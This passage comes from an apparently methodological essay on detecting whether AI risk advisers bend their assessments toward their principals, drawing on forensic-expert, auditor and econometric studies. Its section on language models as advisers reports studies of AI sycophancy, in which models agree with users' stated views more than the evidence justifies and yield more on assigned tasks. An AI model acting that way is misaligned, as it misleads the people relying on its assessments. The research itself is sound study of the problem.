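The earlier forecasts show that only one of these advisers gave a different forecast after joining the new principal. Comparing only the first and last columns would not reveal this difference.

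This test can fail in both directions. An adviser who reads one frightening result, resigns the next day and joins a campaign group will show no earlier trend, so a sincere change of mind can look like bending. An adviser who wants a job at the campaign group may start bending toward its view months before getting an offer, which looks like a sincere change of mind. Recording when the adviser and the group first discussed a job would help with the second problem. A small sample can also hide an earlier drift. If individual advisers' estimates typically change by 8 points for unrelated reasons, researchers need about 31 switchers to detect an average shift of 4 points, but about 125 to detect a 2-point drift beforehand.

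People who switch sides may also be unusual. In Neal's survey, the psychologists with the strongest views were those who would never work for the prosecution, so no study could observe them on both sides. A study of switchers would likewise miss AI researchers who would never join a company, or never leave one for a campaign group.

### When the adviser persuades the principal

Principals ask for advice because it may change what they do, and Jost and colleagues found evidence that it does. In a sample of 258 White House meetings, the president asked others for information or opinions in about a third of his remarks. Across the full set of meetings, the researchers averaged the advisers' hawkishness, giving more weight to those who spoke more. The predicted number of conflictual decisions, such as threats or the use of force, rose from 0.14 per meeting with the least hawkish group to 0.42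 with the most hawkish. The researchers controlled for the president's own hawkishness, which had no clear relationship with the decisions.

Presidents might invite hawks when they already intend to use force. Jost and colleagues therefore controlled for the topics on the agenda. They also ran a separate analysis that did not use the meetings and instead compared the hawkishness of the most senior officials each month with the country's involvement in military disputes. The relationship remained. It is still a correlation, and the finding about presidents' own views rests on only eight people. The study also measured decisions, not whether presidents changed their beliefs. But the results are a good reason not to assume that influence runs only from principal to adviser.

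Persuasion will look like bending if researchers measure principals' views after the advice and assume the advice didn't influence them. For example, two principals might both start by putting a risk at 20%, as outside forecasters do. One has an adviser who honestly estimates 30% from the evidence, the other has an adviser who honestly estimates 10%, and each principal fully accepts the advice. If a researcher uses the principals' later statements, each adviser will differ from the outside forecasters by exactly as much as the principal does, which gives a β of 1. The researcher would wrongly conclude that both advisers had bent their estimates toward their principals' views.

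Scoring the principals from texts written before the advice avoids this mistake. Both principals started at 20%, so their views can't explain why the advisers disagreed.

Document dates don't always show who influenced whom. An adviser may persuade a principal in a private meeting in March, hear the principal repeat the argument in a speech in April, and publish the assessment in May. Anthropic revised its 2025 sabotage report in response to METR's questions before either organisation published anything. With a long-serving adviser, even the principal's earlier view may come from earlier advice. The safest position score is from before the two first worked together, so an adviser's first assessment for a new principal is especially valuable.

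Advisers also vary in how much they influence their principals. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the US government took it offline in 2026, but that its evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision. When a principal ignores its advisers, researchers need to worry less that the advisers persuaded it.

### News that reaches both

In September 2026, after alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A federal adviser who became more worried that month may have been following the president or reacting to the same reports.

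Independent forecasters who answer the same question on the same dates can help separate bending from a shared response to news. Suppose news moves a principal from 10% to 25% and the adviser from 20% to 28%. Dividing the adviser's 8-point rise by the principal's 15-point rise gives an estimated β of 0.53. If independent forecasters rose by 7 points over the same weeks, only 1 point of the adviser's rise remains unexplained, and the estimate falls to about 0.07.

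The adviser and the independent panel have to give their forecasts at nearly the same times. If the panel gave its second set of answers just before the news broke, it would show no change, and all 8 points would look like bending. Researchers can ask the panel again soon after major events, or compare only changes between dates when both groups gave forecasts. They also need outsiders who would respond to the news as the adviser would. Computer security specialists, whoever employs them, may react more strongly to a report about hacking than economists do.

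### A new principal the adviser did not choose

Elections, resignations and reorganisations can give an adviser a new principal without the adviser moving. They avoid the main weakness of studying switchers, because the adviser's own change of mind didn't cause the change. An event study measures what happens to reports before and after it:

r_it = a_i + d_t + Σ_k b_k × ΔP_i × 1(t − T_i = k) + e_it

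Here r_it is adviser *i*'s report at date *t*, a_i is that adviser's usual level, and d_t is whatever moved all advisers at that date, such as news. The new principal arrives at date T_i, and ΔP_i is the new principal's view minus the old one's. 1(t − T_i = k) equals 1 when the report comes *k* months after the arrival and 0 otherwise, with negative *k* for earlier months. The term e_it is random variation.

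Each b_k is the share of the change in the principal's view that has appeared in reports by month *k*, measured from the last month before the arrival. If bending is the only effect present, b_k should be near zero before the arrival and near β afterwards. Advisers who keep the same principal have a ΔP of zero, so they only help estimate d_t.

For example, a new principal who puts the risk at 10% replaces one who put it at 40%. The adviser's reported estimate falls from 30% to 25%, while those of comparable advisers elsewhere rise from 30% to 31%. The adviser's estimate has fallen 6 points relative to the others, and the principal's has fallen 30, so *b* is 6/30, or 0.2. Part of this could be honest deference if the new principal has useful information. A newly elected politician probably has less private information about AI than a company does, so this method suits changes of government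 better than changes of chief executive.

Staff may leave when the principal changes, and their departure can look like bending. If four members of a team believe 45% and six believe 20%, the team's average is 30%. When the four resign, the average falls to 20%, though nobody has changed an estimate. The equation avoids this error by giving each adviser a separate a_i, so it compares people only with themselves. But it can't show how the four would have reported under the new principal, and they may have resigned because they refused to bend.

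### The renamed AI institutes

The change of US administration in January 2025 is an obvious candidate for such a study, because federal advisers on AI risk didn't choose their new principal. But they all got the same one on the same day, so the comparison group has to come from outside the US government.

The British institute is a flawed comparison because it was changing too. The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June, according to slides from its parent agency, NIST (2025). *Position* (2026) sees both renamings as part of a shift in public emphasis away from checking for catastrophic risks before AI models are released, though each had its own cause. If US reports became 6 points less alarmed and British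 ones 4 points less alarmed, using Britain as the comparison would show an American effect of only 2 points.

The British renaming also didn't involve a new government, so it is a poor test of how advisers respond to a new principal. At most, it could show how they respond when the same ministers announce different priorities.

Published analyses of these changes mainly cover what the institutes do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety toward national security. Neither that paper nor *Position* compares the institutes' assessments of the same risk before and after the changes, so neither can show whether staff judged evidence differently.

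*Silent Revision* (2026) is a closer model for such a comparison. It codes changes between versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, separates real weakening from cosmetic edits such as renumbered risk levels, and records whether the company announced each change. For example, one company replaced a statement that a safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing with one that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". But these frameworks contain companies' commitments, not advisers' estimates of danger.

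A government can also change what an institute assesses without changing the institute's judgement. The British institute's new remit excluded bias and freedom of speech and concentrated on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. The minister said its work "won't change", and the institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

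Suppose an institute publishes five reports a year on bias, which each score 30 for alarm, and five on weapons, which each score 70. If it replaces the bias reports with more on weapons, its average score rises from 50 to 70, even though its staff rate each danger as before. Both new remits cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so assessments of those dangers are the best place to look for changed judgement.

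Changes in official vocabulary can also affect the scores. In late September 2026 an executive order directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI has become CAISSI, and the remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". A scoring program might still score the new page as a warning about superintelligence. Researchers should use the same term in both versions before scoring them.

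The American record after the change is also incomplete. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, although NIST lists one of a Chinese model released that month. The centre's leadership has also been unstable, with Fall resigning after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the report feared that this could mute the centre's findings, but their concern is not a measurement of bending.

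Britain's AI Security Institute has since had a change of principal that it didn't choose. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved the department responsible for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

The event-study equation needs ΔP, however, and Burnham had said little about AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had held a junior version of the same job since September 2025, so at that level the principal hardly changed. Departures may complicate the comparison as well, since the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave during such reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

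### Warnings that prevent the harm

Even when researchers have dated every view correctly, advice can change the outcome they use to judge it. Suppose an adviser says that each of 100 AI models has a 40% chance of causing harm, which is accurate for models released without extra safeguards. In response, the principal adds safeguards to all 100, reducing the risk to 10%. Ten models then cause harm, and the adviser appears to have overestimated the risk by 30 percentage points.

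This can produce false evidence of bending. Suppose the principal who added safeguards was alarmed and put the risk at 60%. A dismissive principal, who puts it at 10%, gets the same 40% forecast for 100 similar models and ignores it, and 40 of the models cause the harm. The adviser's forecasts are 30 points too high for the alarmed principal and exactly right for the dismissive one. Dividing that 30-point difference in error by the 50-point difference between the principals' views gives a β of 0.6, even though the adviser never bent.

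Sometimes no single forecast can be right. If a principal adds safeguards only when the reported risk is above 25%, and those safeguards cut the actual risk from 40% to 10%, then any report above 25% will be too high and any report of 25% or less will be too low.

The adviser can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each action the principal might take, such as a 40% chance of harm without safeguards and 10% with them. Researchers then score only the forecast that matches what the principal did. The alarmed principal's models cause harm 10% of the time and the dismissive principal's models 40% of the time, so both scored forecasts are accurate.

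Average forecasts are not enough if the principal protects some models and not others. Suppose half of the models have a 60% risk without safeguards, the other half have a 20% risk, and safeguards remove three quarters of any risk. The average risk is 40% without safeguards and 10% with them. A sensible principal protects the riskier half, whose risk falls to 15%, and leaves the others at 20%. An adviser who had forecast only the averages would look 20 points too alarmed about the unprotected models and 5 points too relaxed about the protected ones. The adviser should instead forecast each model's risk with and without safeguards (60% and 15%, or 20% and 5%), before the principal decides and using the same evidence.

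Researchers still can't see what would have happened to a protected model without its safeguards. But if the principal follows a fixed threshold and releases enough models, researchers can compare the models just below it with those just above it. Models with reported risks of 24% and 26% should be nearly alike, but only those at 26% get safeguards. If 24% of the unprotected models cause harm and only 6.5% of the protected ones do, the warnings just above the threshold were probably accurate and the safeguards probably worked.

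An adviser who knows the threshold can spoil this comparison by reporting 24% for a model when the evidence supports 30%. Researchers should therefore check whether reports cluster just below 25%, as euro-area governments' deficit forecasts clustered just below the 3% limit.

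## Experiments that assign the principal at random

Suppose a researcher hires 100 advisers, gives them all the same evidence, and tosses a coin to decide whether each one works for an alarmed principal or a dismissive one. The assignment doesn't depend on the advisers' opinions, so the two groups' honest estimates should be equal on average, apart from chance. This removes sorting and also the effect of shared news, because anything that happens during the study reaches both groups. And since the researcher fixes the principals' views beforehand, the advisers can't have persuaded them. β is then the difference between the groups' average reports divided by the difference between the principals' views.

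Random assignment doesn't remove honest deference, however. If an honest adviser gives the principal's view a weight of *w*, the groups' reports differ on average by

difference = [β + (1 − β)w] × (gap between the principals' views)

If β is 0.25 and *w* is 0.1, a researcher who ignored deference would estimate β at 0.325. The cleanest test uses principals whose views carry no information about the case. Criminal courts come close to this, because prosecutors usually argue that a defendant is dangerous and defence lawyers usually argue the opposite, whoever the defendant is.

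### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They offered free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders to anyone who would return a few weeks later to score case files for pay. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up and all but 10 returned. Each then spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the lawyer made slightly slanted but realistic remarks, such as that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending, and hinted at more paid work. Participants earned $400. There was no current legal case, and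 everyone scored the same files, which came from old cases. Only four participants guessed the deception.

With one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the expert judges personality traits and gives a score of up to 40. The other, the Static-99, relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. On each of the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Static-99 scores differed in the same direction, but by less. The largest effect was *d* = 0.85, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time at that effect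 size, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a PCL-R score more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That roughly tenfold difference probably exaggerates the effect of hiring. Because the average gap was three points and 29% of gaps exceeded six, experts on the same side must also have disagreed with one another more than the 3% figure assumes. With that much disagreement, and again assuming a normal curve, about 13% of pairs would show such a gap even if hiring had no effect. Allegiance would then have roughly doubled the rate of large gaps.

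The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not explain the difference. Murrie told Childress (2013, *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*) that nearly everyone thought allegiance was a problem but almost nobody thought they had it themselves. Older experts suspected younger ones, and state employees suspected people in private practice. An AI risk adviser's sincere statement of independence is therefore weak evidence that the adviser's β is zero. But Murrie also said that some participants showed no bias (Association for Psychological Science, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*), so the experiment doesn't show that every expert bends.

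The experiment had no neutral client, so it can't show whether prosecution experts raised their scores, defence experts lowered theirs, or both. Neither lawyer asked for a particular score, so there is no way to calculate β. The experts also received the slanted remarks, the fee and the hint of future work together, so any of the three could have produced the effect.

### When allegiance is stronger

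An article from Palo Alto University attributes the difference between the tools to the PCL-R's reliance on clinical inference, whereas the Static-99 is more structured and needs less subjective judgement. AI risk ratings such as "low" and "very low" are less structured than either tool. The PCL-R has a scoring manual, and in research settings two experts' scores for the same person fall within two points of each other 92% of the time. No comparable figure exists for two advisers who both call a model's risk "low". Asking whether a model completes a given task in more than half of 100 attempts is closer to the Static-99. If the forensic pattern applies to AI, an adviser's risk ratings should shift toward the principal's view more than the same adviser's answers to questions of this kind.

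Allegiance also depends on the strength of the evidence. In a 2016 experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, 100 experts on witness suggestibility reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old in a simulated abuse case. The researchers randomly varied which side had hired each expert and whether the interview was sound or full of leading questions. The experts then said what they would focus on if they testified. Their answers favoured the side that had hired them when the interview was sound, but when it was blatantly flawed, experts on both sides concentrated on its flaws. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes this result correctly in its text but reverses it in its headline. McAuliff and Arter suggest that allegiance may be common in practice, because most real interviews are neither very good nor very bad. Most evidence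 about AI risk is similarly inconclusive.

The hiring side had no significant effect on the experts' ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality. With 50 experts on each side, the study could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.56 or more, so it may have missed a moderate one. But the study suggests that an adviser may give an unbiased number while choosing which evidence to emphasise based on who hired them. Researchers could look for this by asking people who don't know who hired the adviser to judge which side a report favours. McAuliff and Arter did this, and their raters noticed the slant.

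### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to stop advisers from bending their assessments, using pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to collect the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

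The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
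- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings, and 29% falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new rules, auditors' readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the repeats, which removed 50% to 70% of the understatement. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, so the new rules changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

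The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. Someone who read only the audit reports could have missed this improvement, because more honest reporting raised the figures while lower emissions reduced them.

Duflo and colleagues measured how well a reform worked, while Murrie and Boccaccini directly measured whether experts' assessments bent toward the client. Murrie and Boccaccini changed only who the experts thought had hired them, so the difference between their groups came from the client. Duflo and colleagues changed hiring, pay and checking together, so their experiment shows that the whole package works but can't isolate the effect of any one part. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business despite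 the repeat visits if plants could still choose whom to hire.

AI companies could adopt a similar package without first measuring their evaluators' β. Several developers could pay into a pool that assigns evaluators at random for a fixed fee, and a second team could rerun a fifth of the tests. The second team could check repeatable measurements, such as how often a model evades a safeguard, but could only offer another opinion on the chance of a catastrophe.

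### A test for AI risk advisers

No one appears to have run either kind of experiment on people who assess AI risk. A version of the forensic experiment could use a single dossier about an unnamed AI model, containing capability tests, safeguard tests and the developer's safety argument. The evidence should be mixed, because clear evidence may suppress bending. Each participant would read the dossier as a paid adviser to a client, estimate the probability of a precisely defined harm, and rate the risk from "very low" to "high". Comparing the two answers would show whether advisers bend loose ratings more than exact estimates.

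The instructions would randomly say that the client puts the probability at 10% or at 50%, and that the client hasn't seen the dossier. Half the participants in each group would send the client their answers under their own names. The other half would answer privately, knowing that the client will never see what they wrote. Suppose the dossier alone would lead advisers to say 30%, an honest adviser gives the client's view a weight of 0.1, and β is 0.25 for answers that the client sees and zero for private ones. The averages would be:

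| | Client says 10% | Client says 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | 28% | 32% | 4 points |
| Attributed answers | 23.5% | 36.5% | 13 points |

The clients' views are 40 points apart. Private answers differ by 4 points, so their slope is 4/40 = 0.1, which is the honest deference. Attributed answers differ by 13 points, so their slope is 13/40 = 0.325. The earlier formula then gives β = (0.325 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.25.

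An adviser who has unconsciously adopted the client's outlook will also bend in private, and this calculation would count that bending as deference. To detect it, the researcher could show other groups the same 10% or 50% but attribute it to an unrelated, equally well-informed organisation. If private answers move more when the number comes from the client, the extra movement is probably unconscious bending. Another group that sees no view would show whether advisers bend more toward reassurance or toward alarm.

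To detect an effect of *d* = 0.5 between two groups, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.5² ≈ 63

people in each, or 64 after a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation. What *d* = 0.5 means in percentage points depends on how much the advisers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment had a standard deviation of 23 points. If readers of the dossier disagreed as much, *d* = 0.5 would be 11.5 points, and a five-point shift would take about 330 people per group. A shared dossier and a narrower question should reduce the disagreement.

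Testing whether attributed answers move more than private ones takes a larger sample because it compares two differences. If the effect of the client's view is larger by *d* = 0.5 for attributed answers, detecting that takes about 125 people in each of the four groups.

Adjusting for an earlier estimate from each adviser can reduce the required sample. If the earlier and later estimates correlate at 0.8, the reduction is 64%, from 64 people per group to about 23. But asking advisers to assess the same dossier before they learn the client's view could prevent the bending the researcher wants to measure. In the investment experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, people who evaluated the options before learning about their commission gave less biased advice. The earlier estimate should therefore concern a different model, perhaps as an exercise in a training session some weeks before.

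### Deception, stakes and recruitment

The forensic experiment depended on a lie, and the researchers doubt they could repeat it. "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again," Boccaccini told Pacific Standard. AI risk advisers are a smaller community, and news of a fake client would spread quickly. Researchers can avoid lying by recruiting real clients with different views, such as a developer and a campaign group, and assigning advisers to them at random. But real clients differ in more than their views. A developer may know things about its models that a campaign group doesn't, so advisers would have reason to defer to it more.

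The stakes would also be artificial. Advisers in the experiment would have a fee of a few hundred dollars and a short meeting, while those in a real job have a salary, colleagues and years of shared work, which could make them bend much more. But a real assessment may also face critical readers and affect the adviser's reputation, which could make them bend less. The experiment could show that a client's view changes advisers' answers and which questions it affects most, but its β might be too high or too low for advisers inside a company.

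Finding enough qualified people may be the hardest part. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed their survey. At that rate, recruiting 128 people for just two groups would take more than 4,200 invitations. Murrie and Boccaccini had more success by offering training and pay. Researchers could also admit superforecasters or graduate students, but people who don't make their living from AI risk advice have less reason to please a client.

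### Language models as advisers

A researcher can have a language model assess the same dossier thousands of times, changing only the user's stated view. Models often show sycophancy, agreeing with the user more than the evidence justifies. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which resembles paying an adviser for closeness to the principal's view. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed personal disputes with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher in quality and trusted it more.

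In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) estimated something close to β. They wrote 349 factual and moral claims and generated about 32 prompts for each, in which the user seemed to believe the claim, doubt it or have no opinion. Other language models judged how probable each prompt and each answer made the claim seem. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed belief on the user's, with both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). To limit honest deference, they chose claims on which users were unlikely to know more than the model, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence.

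Among the leading models of August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 (indistinguishable from zero) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A score of 28 means that if a user's belief rises from 20% to 80%, the model's might rise from about 40% to 60%. When the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim, every model deferred more, and the leading models scored between 17 and 70. At a score of 70, the same change in the user's belief moves the model's from about 27% to 73%. A principal who tells a model to write a report explaining why a system is safe should therefore expect more agreement than one who asks whether it is safe.

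The ranking of models is more reliable than their scores. When the two judging models were used separately, one gave every tested model a higher score on assigned tasks than the other did, by 6 to 34 points. The claims covered subjects such as nutrition, history and the paranormal, and AI risk was not one of the seven categories.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated deference to the user from deference to any stated opinion. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the third person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added only 0.08. Starting from 50%, those shifts would move the model to 58% and then to 60%. A small Llama model shifted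 slightly away from the third person's view, but its log-odds rose by 0.62 when the view was the user's. Both models are old, but the comparison shows why the human experiment needs a group that sees an unrelated organisation's view. Without the third-person condition, a researcher might attribute all of GPT-4o mini's shift to deference to the user.

More recent models also respond to many sources besides the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models questions they normally answered correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from a seemingly reliable source than when it came from the user. By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that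 it hardly mattered whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. The results may differ because the studies used different models or because their prompts described the source differently.

Shapira and colleagues also ran a version of the private-answer test, in which they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models were giving the claim too much weight rather than concealing a better answer to please the user. Models that deferred less to users were also less willing to accept good corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time and those of credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. A model can therefore score low on sycophancy because it rarely accepts suggestions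 from anyone.

The experiment closest to an adviser's job is a reason not to treat models as substitutes for people. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) had models act as senior associates on an audit team and estimate figures such as a company's reserve for unpaid debts. Someone then told the model, without giving a reason, that its estimate was too high or too low. A challenge from the partner in charge of the audit significantly moved the estimate in 9 of 12 model settings. But when the client's finance chief pushed for the client's preferred figure, OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never moved toward it. Hints about a promotion or a job with the client made the models revise their estimates less, and they described the hints as threats to their independence. The forensic experts, by contrast, gave their clients more favourable scores after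 a meeting that included a hint of more work.

The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 also yielded almost only when pushed toward the more cautious figure. If such a model assessed AI risk in the same way, it would bend toward an alarmed user's view but not toward a dismissive user's. A researcher who tested it only with dismissive users would conclude that it didn't bend.

Even where models and people both bend, their standardized effect sizes aren't comparable. Kauk asked 241 models the same question about extinction or disempowerment without stating an opinion, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 23 for the AI researchers. An effect of *d* = 0.5 would therefore be 2.3 points among models and 11.5 among researchers. The models also share much of their training data, so they provide far less independent evidence than 241 people would. A thousand answers from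 one model can measure β precisely, but only for that model.

That is enough for a principal deciding whether to trust a particular model's assessments. The principal can submit the same dossier repeatedly with different stated views, or with none, and see how much the answer changes. Researchers can also use models to prepare the human experiment cheaply, for example by having them flag wording in the client's message that accidentally adds new evidence about the risk.

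## Inference with few advisers and few principals

A thousand answers from one language model say little about other models, and forecasts from people have the same limitation. Suppose six advisers each answer 50 questions, and a researcher measures the gap between each of the 300 forecasts and a benchmark. An adviser who expects trouble from one AI capability usually expects it from others too, so one adviser's 50 gaps are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. If each adviser supplies *k* gaps and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average gap is larger than it would be with independent data. Statisticians call the ratio the design effect:

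design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

With a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 300 forecasts carry about as much information as 300/10.8 ≈ 28 independent ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations of this kind between 0 and 0.2, though the range is very wide. Asking each adviser 100 questions instead of 50 would raise the equivalent number of independent forecasts only from 28 to 29, while recruiting six more advisers would double it.

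Advisers to the same principal read the same internal results and talk to one another, so the researcher may have to treat them as one cluster. If the six advisers work in pairs for three principals, and the correlation of 0.2 also holds between colleagues' forecasts, the 300 forecasts provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones.

In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) use data on the minimum wage and the employment of 1.5 million American teenagers to show how much this can matter. The estimated effect was 5.3 standard errors from zero when they treated every teenager as independent, but only 1.4 when they allowed for correlation among teenagers in the same state, which could easily be chance. Teenagers in one state face the same minimum wage, much as colleagues share a principal.

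Researchers learn more from each adviser if the principal is alarmed about some questions and dismissive about others. A company leader who is calm about current models but worried about later ones is a useful principal to study. When researchers estimate β, the ρ in the formula is roughly the correlation between an adviser's errors on different questions multiplied by the correlation between the principal's distances from the honest estimate on those questions. If these correlations are 0.2 and 0.1, ρ is 0.02 and the 300 forecasts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

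### Permutation tests

With only a few principals, a researcher can list every way of labelling them and see how unusual the actual result is. Suppose three principals are alarmed and three are dismissive. Reports to the alarmed principals average 6, 4 and 1 points above the benchmark, and reports to the dismissive ones average 2 points above it, 2 below and 5 below. The group averages differ by 5.3 points.

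If the principals' views had no effect, any three of the six could just as well have carried the label "alarmed". The number of ways to assign the labels is

6!/(3! × 3!) = 20

Only the assignment that swaps the principals at +1 and +2 gives a larger difference than the real one. Counting the real one, two of the 20 assignments give a difference at least this large, so the one-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. If all three alarmed principals had ranked above all three dismissive ones, the p-value would have been 1/20 = 0.05. That is the lowest possible value with three principals in each group, however much the groups differ. With one alarmed principal and five dismissive ones, there are only six assignments, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

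Position scores can lower this limit. If the six principals all have different scores, the researcher can shuffle the scores instead of two labels. Six scores can be arranged in 720 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001.

MacKinnon and colleagues warn that permutation tests are not always exact. A test is exact only if any principal could equally well have had any label. If the alarmed principals are all campaign groups and the dismissive ones all companies, a low p-value may show only that campaign groups and companies hire different people. The researcher can instead swap labels only between principals of the same type, but this leaves fewer possible assignments. With two alarmed and two dismissive companies, and one alarmed and one dismissive government, there are 6 × 2 = 12 assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 1/12, or about 0.08.

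Advisers who answer the same question also tend to make the same mistake, because the same unexpected event affects all their answers. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops permutation tests for data with two overlapping kinds of cluster, such as advisers and questions.

### Clustered standard errors and the wild bootstrap

Clustered standard errors are the usual way to handle correlated data. They allow for any pattern of correlation within a cluster, but they require many clusters that are independent of one another. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated studies in which only a few units receive a treatment and 100 do not. In a study of bending, the treated units might be principals whose views changed. The simulated treatment had no effect, so a correct test at the 5% level would find an effect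 5% of the time.

| Treated units | How often the standard test finds an effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

With one treated unit, the fitted model matches that unit perfectly, so the formula counts no error there and gives a standard error that is far too small. Adding untreated units doesn't help. MacKinnon and colleagues found that 20 clusters can be enough in favourable cases and 200 too few in unfavourable ones, although some economists treat 50 as enough. Researchers with six clusters should at least require an estimate to be 2.57 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 1.96, though even this is often too lenient.

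The wild cluster bootstrap uses simulated data to judge how large an estimate could be by chance. The researcher fits a model in which β is zero, then tosses a coin for each principal and, on heads, reverses the sign of all the errors in that principal's cluster. Repeating this many times shows what estimates appear when nobody bends. Six principals allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, but researchers can get more by multiplying each cluster's errors by one of six numbers instead of one of two. A harder problem is that the bootstrap usually detects too few effects when only a few clusters are treated, and with one treated cluster it may almost never detect any. Clustered standard errors tend to have the opposite problem in such cases, leading researchers to find bending that isn't there.

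A similar test suits advisers who switch principals. It assumes that if switching had no effect, each adviser's change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The researcher can then reverse the signs of the changes and compare the results with the one observed. Alvarez and colleagues note that this test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six treated units. With six switchers, all six would have to move toward their new principals' views, giving a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03. If one moved away, the p-value would be at least 0.06.

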